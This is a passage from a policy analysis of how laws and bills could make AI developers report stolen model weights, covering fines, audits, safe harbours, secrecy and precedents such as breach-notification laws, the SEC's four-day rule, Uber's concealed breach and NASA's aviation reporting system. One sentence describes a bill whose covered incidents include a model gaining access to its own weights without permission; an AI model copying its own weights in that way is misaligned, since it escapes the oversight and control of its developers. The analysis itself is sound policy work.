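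A confession would not settle whether other copies exist either. When Google questioned Ding in December 2023, he signed a statement that he had deleted any company files in his possession. He did not mention the hundreds of files he had uploaded to another account over the previous year. Google found those by searching its network logs, which would not have recorded any copy made from his personal account to a drive at home.

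A developer also cannot disable a stolen copy of its weights the way it can revoke a stolen password. Some researchers have proposed running models only on chips that check for permission, so that the weights would be useless elsewhere. This might stop a future thief from using the weights, but it cannot be added to weights already stolen in usable form.

A report keeps much of its value even if the stolen weights cannot be recovered. The authority can have logs preserved, identify a shared weakness and warn software makers while the thief is still setting up. If officials know that a rival state has a model that finds software flaws unusually well, they can also require agencies to install fixes sooner and stop assuming that the developer's own restrictions protect anyone from that model.

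### Powers and channels that Congress might add

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would do very little about stolen weights. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their models, so that they could obey a shutdown order after a "covered incident". That term includes a model gaining access to its own weights without permission, but not theft by a person. Even if it covered human theft, the order would stop only the developer's service, cutting off customers while the thief's copy kept running.

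Parts of the bill would help an investigation if Congress extended them to theft. A company under an order would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, and the department could check this with an on-site inspection. The department could also issue subpoenas and investigate abroad where the law allowed. But the bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, longer than most of the other proposals would.

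Emergency orders under the FRONTIER bill would also not bind a thief working alone. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. It would also cover versions modified by further training, but not a copy that the thief had retrained, because the order would not apply to the thief.

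An order could matter if the intruder were still inside the developer's network. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary define a suspension by the absence of particular "safeguards or security measures", so the Secretary could perhaps forbid a developer to use its next model until it had removed the intruder. But the Secretary would have to find that the developer's own work on the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and here the risk would come from the thief. A clause allowing temporary orders to secure weights would be clearer, and such orders would be much less drastic than suspending a model.

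Under Moran's bill, more people would learn of an incident, because a 48-hour notice of an imminent or continuing risk would go to ten members of Congress: the Speaker, the other three party leaders in the two chambers, and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. Congress cannot cut off an intruder, but these ten could ask whether the department had acted on the report, which outsiders could not otherwise know. However, ten more offices would know about an open security hole. The notice to Congress could leave out how the thief got in until the developer had fixed the hole.

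The bill's list of what a developer must report is more useful in a case of theft. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires developers to report any known or suspected attacker, the route of the attack and the weakness involved. Other developers most need to know the route and the weakness, and the state laws require neither.

Developers can also warn one another directly. Several leading companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Lawyers worry that such exchanges could violate antitrust law, because rivals can also use shared information to fix prices or divide a market. A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information in good faith solely to prevent, investigate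 or reduce an AI security risk.

The exemption would also cover agreements to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model, as long as the companies gave written notice first. It would apply to exchanges through the Forum, CAISI and the NSA's AI Security Center, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The Attorney General could seek an injunction against companies that abused the exemption. Google endorsed the bill. Its sponsors include Moran, Lieu, Trahan and Obernolte, whose own bills take quite different approaches.

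The sponsors modelled the bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, such as an intruder's addresses. The bill would therefore add less for weight theft than for distillation or dangerous model behaviour, which the older law covers less clearly. A second legal basis would still be useful, because the older law lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily.

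Sharing under the bill would be voluntary. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said that with the legal risk gone companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", but a company might still not want its rivals to know it had lost its best model. Mandatory reporting could get around that reluctance, because the authority would receive the victim's name but pass on only what others needed, such as the supplier involved and the addresses the intruder used. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, so the others might guess who the victim was, but they would still get the warning.

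The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a centre that could relay this information. ML Strategies describes it as an information-sharing centre for AI threats that would link CAISI with the Office of the National Cyber Director and serve all critical infrastructure. Banks and power companies have had such centres for more than two decades, and these depend on members volunteering information. Passing mandatory reports to the new centre, with the company's name removed, would give it information to share from its first day.

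The authority could also warn developers about intrusions. RAND's 2024 study of weight security described five levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to withstand the most capable states. It concluded that developers could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Those agencies sometimes learn of a foreign operation before its target does. In about a third of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim first learned of the intrusion from an outsider. If the authority could send information as well as receive it, and already had cleared contacts at each developer and a phone line staffed at night, it could tell a company that a spy was in its network before the weights were stolen.

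## Why a developer would report or conceal

None of these responses can start until the developer reports the theft, and the developer may be able to conceal it, because only a few members of its security team may know. Some companies will report voluntarily, because they want the FBI's help or because their managers think it right, but a reporting law has to get the others to report too.

### The choice in numbers

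Suppose a developer knows that someone has copied its weights. Reporting the theft would cost it an amount R, which covers lawyers, staff time, the risk that the news leaks, and any lawsuits that draw on the report. Silence costs nothing unless the theft comes out some other way, which happens with probability q. The developer then pays a penalty P and suffers a further loss L from added liability and lost trust. A developer that cared only about money would report if:

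R < q × (P + L)

Suppose R is $50 million, made up of $5 million for lawyers and staff, $25 million for the risk of a leak and $20 million for lawsuits and enforcement. If q is 0.3, P and L together must exceed $50 million ÷ 0.3, or about $167 million, to deter concealment. A single $1 million fine is enough only if L exceeds about $166 million. A fine of $1 million a day is enough by itself if the theft comes out after 300 days, because 0.3 × $300 million is $90 million, which is more than R.

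Nobody has published real values for any of these terms, but the gap between the two fines is so wide that the comparison holds even if the values used here are far off. If R were only $10 million, the single fine would still have to be combined with an L of more than $32 million.

L is probably large, because when a concealed theft comes out, the developer suffers most of what it hoped to avoid by not reporting and also looks dishonest. If L only equals R, at $50 million, the fine has to exceed $117 million.

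The formula also assumes that a company acts as a single, careful decision-maker. In practice, the decision may fall to an executive who could soon lose their job over the theft and may have left by the time anyone discovers the concealment. Such an executive has more reason to conceal the theft than the formula implies.

### A developer that prefers not to know

A developer has to report only a theft that it knows about or has good grounds to believe happened, which gives it a reason not to look for thefts. Suppose a monitoring system costs $2 million a year and has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a theft. Finding one is worth $60 million to the developer, because it can shut the intruder out before the next model is finished. With no reporting law, the system's expected return is 0.05 × $60 million, or $3 million a year, and the developer buys it. If the developer must report every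 theft it finds, and each report costs it $50 million, the expected return falls to 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million a year, and the developer doesn't buy the system.

Heavier fines make this worse. Suppose L is $50 million. Under a $1 million fine, a developer that finds a theft will conceal it, at an expected cost of 0.3 × $51 million, or about $15 million. It keeps its monitoring system, which still returns $2.2 million a year. Under a $300 million fine, concealing a theft would cost more than reporting it, so the developer stops monitoring to avoid finding anything it would have to report. The authority gets no report in either case, but under the heavier fine the intruder also stays in the network.

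Lowering R, the cost of reporting, below $20 million makes the monitoring system worth buying again and gives the developer less reason to hide what it finds.

Developers have strong reasons of their own to guard their weights, so few would stop monitoring altogether. The temptation to monitor less is more likely to affect marginal decisions, such as whether to pay to keep logs for another year or take a second look at an unusual transfer.

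### Laube and Böhme on audits and fines

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015; journal version 2016) models a fuller version of this problem, in which two identical firms each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report a breach. In the model, a firm that spends nothing on security is certain to suffer a breach, and a breach at one firm can spread to the other.

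The game then runs as follows:

1. A firm that suffers a breach notices it 80 percent of the time.
2. If it notices, it chooses whether to tell the authority. Telling has a cost, through paperwork or publicity.
3. The authority uses each report to help the other firm protect itself.
4. The authority audits some of the firms that reported nothing. An audit always finds a breach if there was one.
5. A firm that fails the audit pays a fine, and also bears the cost of disclosure that it had avoided.

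Firms report only if the chance of an audit is at least D ÷ (D + S), where D is the cost of disclosure and S is the fine. This is the formula above with L equal to R and audits as the only means of discovery. If the fine equals the cost of disclosure, the authority must audit half of all silent firms. Laube and Böhme calculated that this would mean more than 40,000 audits for the 80,000 German companies with more than 50 employees.

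Fines of any size have no effect without audits, because a fine that is never imposed has an expected cost of zero. Audits below the threshold make firms spend more on security but don't lead them to report incidents.

Above the threshold, every firm that notices a breach reports it, so audits catch only firms that noticed nothing. Of 100 firms with a breach, 20 miss it, and at an audit rate of 50 percent ten of those are punished, because an auditor in the model cannot tell ignorance from concealment. Raising either the fine or the audit rate too far therefore makes firms overspend on security and leaves society worse off. The economists concluded that such laws make sense only if breaches spread easily, disclosure costs firms little, detection is good and the authority is very effective at turning reports into useful advice. They found no evidence for the last condition and called the laws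 questionable without it.

Frontier AI differs from the German economy in ways that mostly favour reporting. There are perhaps a dozen developers, so auditing half of them would take six audits, and auditing all of them is feasible. Reporting also has a benefit that the economic model leaves out, because it counts only the firms' own losses. The likely victims of a stolen AI model are mostly outside the industry, and an early report would help protect them by letting software makers fix flaws sooner. However, no real audit finds every theft, which weakens the incentive to report.

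Punishing a firm for not reporting a breach it never noticed is unfair, but it gives firms a reason to look for breaches. In *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities*, Laube and Böhme (2015) treated spending on detection and prevention separately, and found that a reporting duty can make firms spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. A developer that drops its monitoring system does the opposite. The result may not apply to AI laws, which do not punish a developer for a theft it never noticed.

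### The fines in each law and bill

The last column of this table shows the minimum probability of discovery at which a developer with an R and an L of $50 million each would choose to report. It assumes the maximum fine, a duty that covers the theft, 300 days without reporting where the fine is daily, and worldwide revenue of $10 billion for the EU fine.

| Text | Maximum fine for not reporting | Fine in the example | Chance of discovery needed |
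|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 98% |
| New York and Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million | 94% |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | $1 million a day | $300 million | 14% |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | 14% |
| Moran's bill | $2 million a day | $600 million | 8% |

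The state fines are too small to matter to a company that spends billions on computing. New York and California can fine only large frontier developers for failing to report. New York's law gives injured people no right to sue under it, as the insurance industry publisher IRMI explains, though it leaves their rights under other laws intact. In Illinois, only the attorney general can enforce the law. The July FRONTIER bill would fine frontier developers of any size and let state attorneys general who opt in bring cases alongside the U.S. attorney general, so more officials could act against a company that conceals an incident.

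The state bans on misleading statements raise P slightly. The FRONTIER bill's ban is narrower, because it covers only knowing falsehoods in the report that accompanies each new model.

The effect of daily fines depends heavily on how officials use them. If a court imposed a tenth of the maximum under the FRONTIER bill, the fine would be $30 million after 300 days. Concealment would then have an expected cost of 0.3 × $80 million, or $24 million, and the developer would stay silent.

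Daily fines can also discourage a developer that misses the deadline from reporting at all. Reporting 100 days late could cost up to $150 million, which is R plus the fines so far, while staying silent still has an expected cost of 0.3 × $350 million, or $105 million. After 55 days, reporting can cost more than staying silent. A reduced fine for developers that come forward late would fix this. Moran's bill directs the Secretary of Commerce to weigh the degree of blame and any good-faith effort to comply, which would allow such a reduction. The FRONTIER bill's penalty clause lists no such factors.

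### Secrecy and limits on evidence

Other provisions reduce R by limiting who can see a report after the state receives it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). New York's exemption also covers copies that its office passes to other government bodies. Illinois's law also amended the state's Freedom of Information Act, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker.

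Some information will still become public. Each year from January 2027, California must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. New York must do the same from January 2028. Both states must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's security or trade secrets.

The federal bills differ in how far they protect incident reports from public disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives text of Moran's bill exempts the reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from every state and local disclosure law. Sending a report would not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice. The exemption in the July FRONTIER bill covers outside organisations' assessments of very large developers but does not mention incident reports. Officials would have to limit access to those reports and could probably withhold them as confidential business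 information, but a developer's lawyers would not be sure of it. The bill would also send the reports to any state attorney general who opted in, and each state has its own public records law. One added sentence could include incident reports in the existing exemption and extend it to the states.

Moran's bill is the only one of these texts that limits the use of a report as evidence. Courts and agencies could not use a report, or material written solely to prepare it, against the developer that sent it. No federal, state or local government could use the information in the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case. These protections are much stronger than the defense contractors' rule, which provides only that a report is not by itself proof of poor security.

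The protection has three exceptions:

- Agencies may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, or to prevent one.
- The Secretary may use the report to check whether the developer obeyed the reporting duty itself, so a report that arrives late can prove its own lateness.
- Anyone can still be liable for the underlying incident if the proof comes from information "obtained independently of the report".

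In the illustrative figures, limits on evidence would remove the $20 million for lawsuits and enforcement, cutting R to $30 million. Strict secrecy that halved the risk of a leak would cut R further, to $17.5 million. At that level the developer would once again choose to buy the monitoring system, which no increase in fines could achieve.

### Whether a safe harbour shields negligence

The objection to a safe harbour is that it protects the developers who least deserve it. Suppose a thief steals a model through an engineer's account that lacked two-factor authentication, which the company's staff had requested years earlier. The developer reports the theft promptly and fully. The thief then uses the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. The report contains the most candid account of the company's carelessness, but the safe harbour keeps it out of court.

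The usual reply is that the safe harbour protects only the report, not the facts in it. The hospital's lawyers could still demand the access logs, the engineer's testimony and the emails in which staff asked for the extra check, because this evidence existed before the report and was not created solely to prepare it. Without the safe harbour, the developer might have reported nothing, and the hospital would have been no better informed.

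That reply is mostly right, but the hospital has to know about the theft before it can demand anything, and because the report is secret, it may never connect the attack to a stolen model. The exception for independent evidence is also vague about whether officials can use the report to find other evidence. If an official reads the report and then asks for the logs it mentions, a developer could argue that the official did not obtain them independently. The Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in 1972, when it held that prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under immunity must prove that their evidence came from a wholly independent source. Moran's bill does not specify who has to prove independence. It could exclude from protection any records a developer would have kept anyway, however an official learned of them.

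Lawmakers could also make the protection conditional. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends safe harbours for outside auditors and safety researchers that avoid a "liability gap" and apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. The same condition would suit developers. A company would get the protection only if it had kept its access logs, which are also the independent evidence that the reply relies on.

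The FRONTIER bill would leave a wide liability gap for the licensed organisations that assess very large developers. They would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, unless a victim could prove by clear and convincing evidence that the organisation's wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. A careless assessor could lose its licence but would not have to compensate the victims.

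### Employees who might talk

A theft is hard to keep secret if many people know about it. If 20 employees know and each has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent. If legal protection raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance of a leak would rise to 64 percent. A developer could lower that to 23 percent by telling only five people, but five people will struggle to remove an intruder from a large network.

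California protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a frontier developer may not have rules that stop these employees from disclosing information if they reasonably believe that the company is endangering the public or breaking SB 53. Large developers must also investigate internal complaints and send monthly updates to the person who complained, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

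The protection is poorly suited to a concealed theft. Hiding a theft that has injured nobody does not break California's reporting rule, so an employee who disclosed it would have to argue that it endangered the public, which is a matter of judgement. It is also unclear who qualifies. An analyst who noticed an odd transfer probably does, but someone in finance who saw a forensic firm's invoice probably does not.

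Illinois bans retaliation on similar grounds and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Neither Moran's bill nor the July FRONTIER bill protects employees and, unlike the False Claims Act, neither offers them a share of the fine. A share of a $300 million fine would give many employees a reason to report.

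### What an audit could find

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year starting in 2028.

The FRONTIER bill would also require a yearly audit, and it sets out the auditor's access in more detail. The auditor could see all the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer could require sensitive material to be read on site and forbid copying. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie payment to the result. The auditor would check whether the developer complied with its own published safety framework. The auditor might discover a hidden theft, but the bill doesn't direct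 the auditor to search for one.

Very large developers would also have a licensed assessor, which would send its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. This is a better way for the government to learn of problems, because the developer cannot edit the findings first. However, the bill lets an assessor refer only violations of the section on assessments to the attorney general, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An assessor that found a concealed theft could describe it as a weakness in its next findings, but the bill gives it no express power to refer the concealment.

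Audits are also much worse at catching deliberate deception than sloppiness. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and it can rule out serious deception only at the highest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judge the top two not yet feasible. An authority should therefore not expect today's audits to work like those in the economists' model.

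Even a mediocre audit helps. If a yearly audit finds three in ten hidden thefts, and there is already a 30 percent chance that a theft is discovered some other way, the chance of discovery rises to 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent. The table compares this with the measures that lower R.

| What the law provides | R | q | P + L needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a duty to report | $50 million | 0.30 | $167 million |
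| Limits on evidence | $30 million | 0.30 | $100 million |
| Limits on evidence and strict secrecy | $17.5 million | 0.30 | $58 million |
| A yearly audit | $50 million | 0.51 | $98 million |
| All of these | $17.5 million | 0.51 | $34 million |

A developer that conceals a theft gets no safe harbour, so L stays at $50 million. With all the measures in place, the developer would report even without a fine.

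### Making it an offence not to look

A developer that keeps no logs can still avoid exposure, because employees and auditors cannot reveal what it never recorded. Penalizing missing logs instead of undetected thefts would give developers a reason to look for thefts, without fining those that looked carefully but missed one.

A requirement to keep access records can also be enforced with a much smaller fine. An auditor can see in an afternoon whether a company records who read its weight files, so q, the chance of detecting a violation, is close to 1. In the earlier example, the developer saved $1.5 million a year by doing without a monitoring system, so any certain fine above that amount would make the system worth buying. Even the state laws allow a fine that large, at least for repeat offenders in New York and Illinois, who face up to $3 million.

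The state laws already contain a weak version of this duty. California and New York can fine large developers for breaking their own published safety frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company secures unreleased weights and identifies critical safety incidents. A company that promised to log every read of its weight files would break the law if it stopped, even if nobody had stolen anything. But each company writes its own framework, and a promise to monitor access "as appropriate" would be very hard to break.

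The FRONTIER bill would let officials close that loophole. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including for weight security and for identifying incidents, and could use them to make developers keep specific logs for a set period. These requirements would apply only to large developers.

The bill's 72-hour period starts when a developer "learns facts", so evidence in logs that no one reads would not start it. The minimum requirements would therefore also have to make developers check their logs regularly and record the result of each check. For instance, they could compare each month's outgoing traffic with the size of the weight files.

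## What disclosure duties have done in other industries

The incentive model used invented figures because nobody has measured how AI developers respond to a reporting duty. Researchers have measured how other companies respond, mostly companies that lost customers' data. Their results are hard to combine, partly because a disclosure law can "deter" in three senses. A company that knows it will have to admit a breach may spend more on preventing one. Thieves may lose interest if quick reports make the stolen data less useful. A company that fears publicity may stay silent or disclose the breach when few people are paying attention.

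### Breach notification and identity theft

In 2003 California became the first state to make companies tell people about a breach of their personal data, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare changes in a state after its law took effect with changes over the same period in states without one.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints that consumers sent to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009 to estimate that these laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier draft with fewer years of data (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2008) found no statistically significant effect, so the effect is probably too small to detect without a lot of data. Identity theft cost about $56 billion in 2005, and breaches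 caused up to 35 percent of known cases. If those cases cost as much on average as the rest, a 6.1 percent cut would still save up to $1.2 billion a year.

The 6.1 percent reduction could come from better security or from customers who protect themselves, and the complaints data cannot separate the two. In *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011), Romanosky described the research question as whether customers lower their risk when they get a letter about a breach and then check their credit history or close an account. Customers can't respond to a stolen model in these ways, so only the part of the reduction that came from better security could carry over to weight theft, and nobody knows how large that part is.

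Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) found in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that neither the number nor the size of breaches fell after states passed the laws, and that misuse of the data did not fall in the longer term either. Their estimates were close to zero with narrow margins of error, so a lack of data is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. Other researchers, who also used the states' different adoption dates to estimate the effect, found a significant reduction in breaches.

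It is hard to test breach notification laws by counting breaches, because the laws also change how many breaches become public. If a law cut the true number from 100 to 90 but raised the share that became public from 40 to 60 percent, the public count would rise from 40 to 54, and the law would appear to have increased breaches. An AI reporting law would have the same problem in its first years, when a rise in reported thefts could mean that more thefts were happening or that developers were reporting a larger share of them.

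The details of a disclosure law may matter more than whether one exists. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes research by the legal scholar Aniket Kesari, who sorted state breach notification laws by whether companies must also tell regulators, who can enforce the duty, and how likely harm to consumers must be before a company has to act. Kesari concluded that only some kinds of law work, a difference that averages across all 50 states could hide.

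None of this research tests whether disclosure duties deter thieves. They plausibly could for consumer data, because a bank can cancel a stolen card number within minutes of a warning. Nobody can cancel a stolen model, but a report could still set back a foreign intelligence service, because investigators who recognise its tools may find it in other networks and remove it from those too.

### Attacks that companies kept to themselves

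The evidence on companies withholding incidents is better, though it all comes from publicly traded companies. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7 percent after a disclosed attack and by about 3.6 percent in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one. From these reactions, they estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think there is about a 40 percent chance that one occurred.

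Taken at face value, the two figures imply that a company gains by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 0.7 ÷ 3.6, or about 19 percent. The true threshold is probably higher, because managers seem to withhold the more serious attacks, which would have cost more than 0.7 percent to announce. If announcing an attack would have cost 2 percent, the company would gain by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was below about 56 percent.

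Both figures measure what happens when the news becomes public. A confidential report to an authority avoids most of that loss as long as it stays confidential, so a manager who would hide an attack from investors might still report it to an official. The sample also leaves out withheld attacks that outsiders never discovered, which would include a careful theft of weights. Managers who are confident they won't be caught therefore have less to fear than the 3.6 percent suggests.

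Clear rules seem to restrain managers more than vague ones. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded significantly in their own company's shares before news of an attack came out, in cases where the company was withholding the attack. Managers were less likely to trade where state law clearly required a report than where reporting was left to their discretion. Trading is a different offence from concealment, but the finding is another reason to avoid triggers such as "increased risk", which let the company decide whether to report.

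Notification laws may also encourage some concealment. Obaydin, Xu and Zurbruegg (2024), in *The unintended cost of data breach notification laws*, used the laws' different adoption dates and found that the laws raised the risk of a share price crash, meaning a sudden and unusually large fall. They attribute this to managers hoarding bad news until they can't hold it back any longer, so that it all reaches the market at once. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the hoarding, and mandatory breach announcements could cause some sudden falls even if every manager were honest.

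Companies that announce a breach can still choose the day. Foerderer and Schuetz, in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied American announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the news was. According to *Firms time announcements of data breaches to bury the bad news* (2022), they estimated that announcing on a busy news day cut the median loss in market value from $347 million to $85 million. A short deadline leaves companies little room to time an announcement, and they have no reason to time a report that stays confidential.

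Concealing a state-backed theft can be expensive, as it was for Yahoo. In late 2014 its security team learned that Russian hackers had copied data on hundreds of millions of accounts, and the United States later charged two Russian intelligence officers over the theft. Yahoo told the public only in September 2016, while Verizon was buying its main business. Verizon then took $350 million off the price, partly because of an older breach that came to light that December. The securities regulator fined Yahoo $35 million, a tenth of the price cut.

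### The four-day rule for public companies

That regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), now requires a public company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it (SEC, 2023). Most companies have had to comply since 18 December 2023. The deadline depends on when the company makes that determination, which is a weakness, although the rule forbids unreasonable delay in making it. The filing describes the nature, scope, timing and impact of the incident and need not include technical details.

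*SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, a University of Washington thesis from August 2026, concludes that companies have disclosed breaches far more quickly since the SEC's cybersecurity rule took effect. Before the rule, 43 percent of the breaches in 2021 were disclosed in SEC filings, after 79 days on average, according to *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* (Sivesind, 2025). Companies' first filings are now shorter and less specific, but more likely to have a follow-up. This is roughly what supporters of staged reporting hope for, and better than the record of defense contractors, who seldom send a second report.

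Companies have made few filings. The law firm Debevoise (2025) had counted 26 companies that used the mandatory form by February 2025. *Form 8-K Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Trends* (Morrison 2025) cites a wider count by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, which found 80 filings by 54 companies about 55 incidents up to 19 January 2025. Only 51 percent of those filings used the mandatory item. Most of the rest used an item for voluntary disclosures, and the others used a third item. About 40 percent of the incidents involved theft of corporate data, the closest category in these counts to theft of model weights.

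Part of the reason is that SEC staff asked companies in May 2024 to use the voluntary item for incidents they had not judged material. American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* cites a Debevoise count of 29 companies that made mandatory filings and 50 that made voluntary ones in the two years after that request. Filing voluntarily lets a company disclose an incident without conceding that it is serious. Investors probably lose little, since they learn of the incident either way. An AI law could similarly let developers send precautionary notices without admitting that an event met the legal definition.

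The rule also lets a company delay its filing if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, an exception that matters for espionage. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company disclosed the theft on 12 July, 84 days after learning of it. A company has to tell the government what happened to get a delay, so the duty to inform the public gave AT&T a reason to work closely with the FBI.

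#### The campaign to repeal it

On 22 May 2025, five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind the rule. According to LexBlog, they argued that public disclosure conflicts directly with confidential reporting requirements. In April 2026, the *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, repeated the request and asked the SEC to also rescind a companion rule that requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk.

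The SEC has moved toward the petitioners' position but has not yet granted their request. In 2025, according to CyberScoop, it withdrew a separate proposal that would have required investment funds and advisers to report significant incidents to it. Its plans for 2026, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC’s 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026), do not list the incident rule by name, but they include a general proposal to "rationalize" company disclosures, projected for October 2026, that could affect the rule.

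The banks say that even a filing without technical details tells attackers which companies are weak, and that future AI systems could search the filings for targets. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, told American Banker that calling such a filing a roadmap for attackers "is a stretch". Dalton seems right about what a filing contains, but the banks' argument about extortion is stronger. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported its own victim, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for failing to disclose the attack, although the rule had not yet taken effect. Someone who had stolen weights could similarly threaten to report a developer that had missed its deadline, but the threat would not work against a developer that had already reported the theft.

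The banks, the most determined opponents of the SEC's rule, accept a duty to report incidents confidentially to the government, which is the kind of duty the AI laws impose. John Carlson of the American Bankers Association told American Banker that reporting to federal regulators is appropriate because the notice "is not public".

The companion rule on yearly descriptions is a closer match for AI developers' published safety frameworks, and it has achieved less. Elina Haapamäki and Jukka Sihvonen studied the 2024 annual reports of 3,440 companies. Aalto University reported the result under the title *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*. Investors react to news of an incident, but apparently not to descriptions of a board's commitment to security.

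The SEC's rule would require companies to disclose few thefts of model weights. It covers Alphabet, Google's parent, and Meta, but not privately held developers. A theft could also be material to a company that sells little besides its models but immaterial to one that earns most of its money from advertising.

### Uber's payment to its hackers

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer. They had found a key to the company's cloud storage in its private GitHub code and used it to copy data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers. Ten days earlier Sullivan had testified to the FTC, which was investigating a similar breach from 2014. State laws required Uber to tell the drivers whose licence numbers the hackers had taken.

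Uber instead paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. The drivers and the FTC heard nothing until November 2017, when a new chief executive disclosed the breach and fired Sullivan. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the states.

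In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceedings and of misprision of a felony, which means actively concealing a known crime. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, Sullivan's lawyers argued among other things that the confidentiality agreements had authorised the hackers' access after the fact. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected that argument and upheld the conviction in March 2025.

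Notification laws were in force throughout, but they did not stop Uber from concealing the breach. The concealment came out because the management changed, and an authority can't count on that happening. The conviction of Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, may still influence others in his role, since a personal conviction is harder to dismiss as a business expense than a fine on the company.

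Copying model weights without permission will usually be a federal crime, so misprision could apply to a theft even if no AI law required a report. But misprision requires some act of concealment. An executive who paid a thief to sign a false statement would run a serious risk of prosecution. One who merely told nobody probably would not, if the company was under no investigation that silence could obstruct. In that case, only a reporting duty makes silence unlawful.

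### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation has a voluntary reporting system that receives about 100,000 reports a year. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

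The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend them, so in 1976 NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA has no power over pilots. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, as it is now known:

- A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
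- NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, may telephone for details. They then remove everything that identifies the sender and return the identifying strip as proof of filing.
- The FAA may not use the report to punish the sender. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the sender filed within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the sender has no other violation in the past five years.
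- Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

The immunity for pilots who report their own mistakes is narrow, and it works partly because they gain from filing even when nobody else noticed the mistake. This incentive also inflates the number of reports, since some pilots file after every doubtful landing as a precaution. The volume shows that people will describe their own errors to a body that can't punish them, but not what fraction of their errors they describe.

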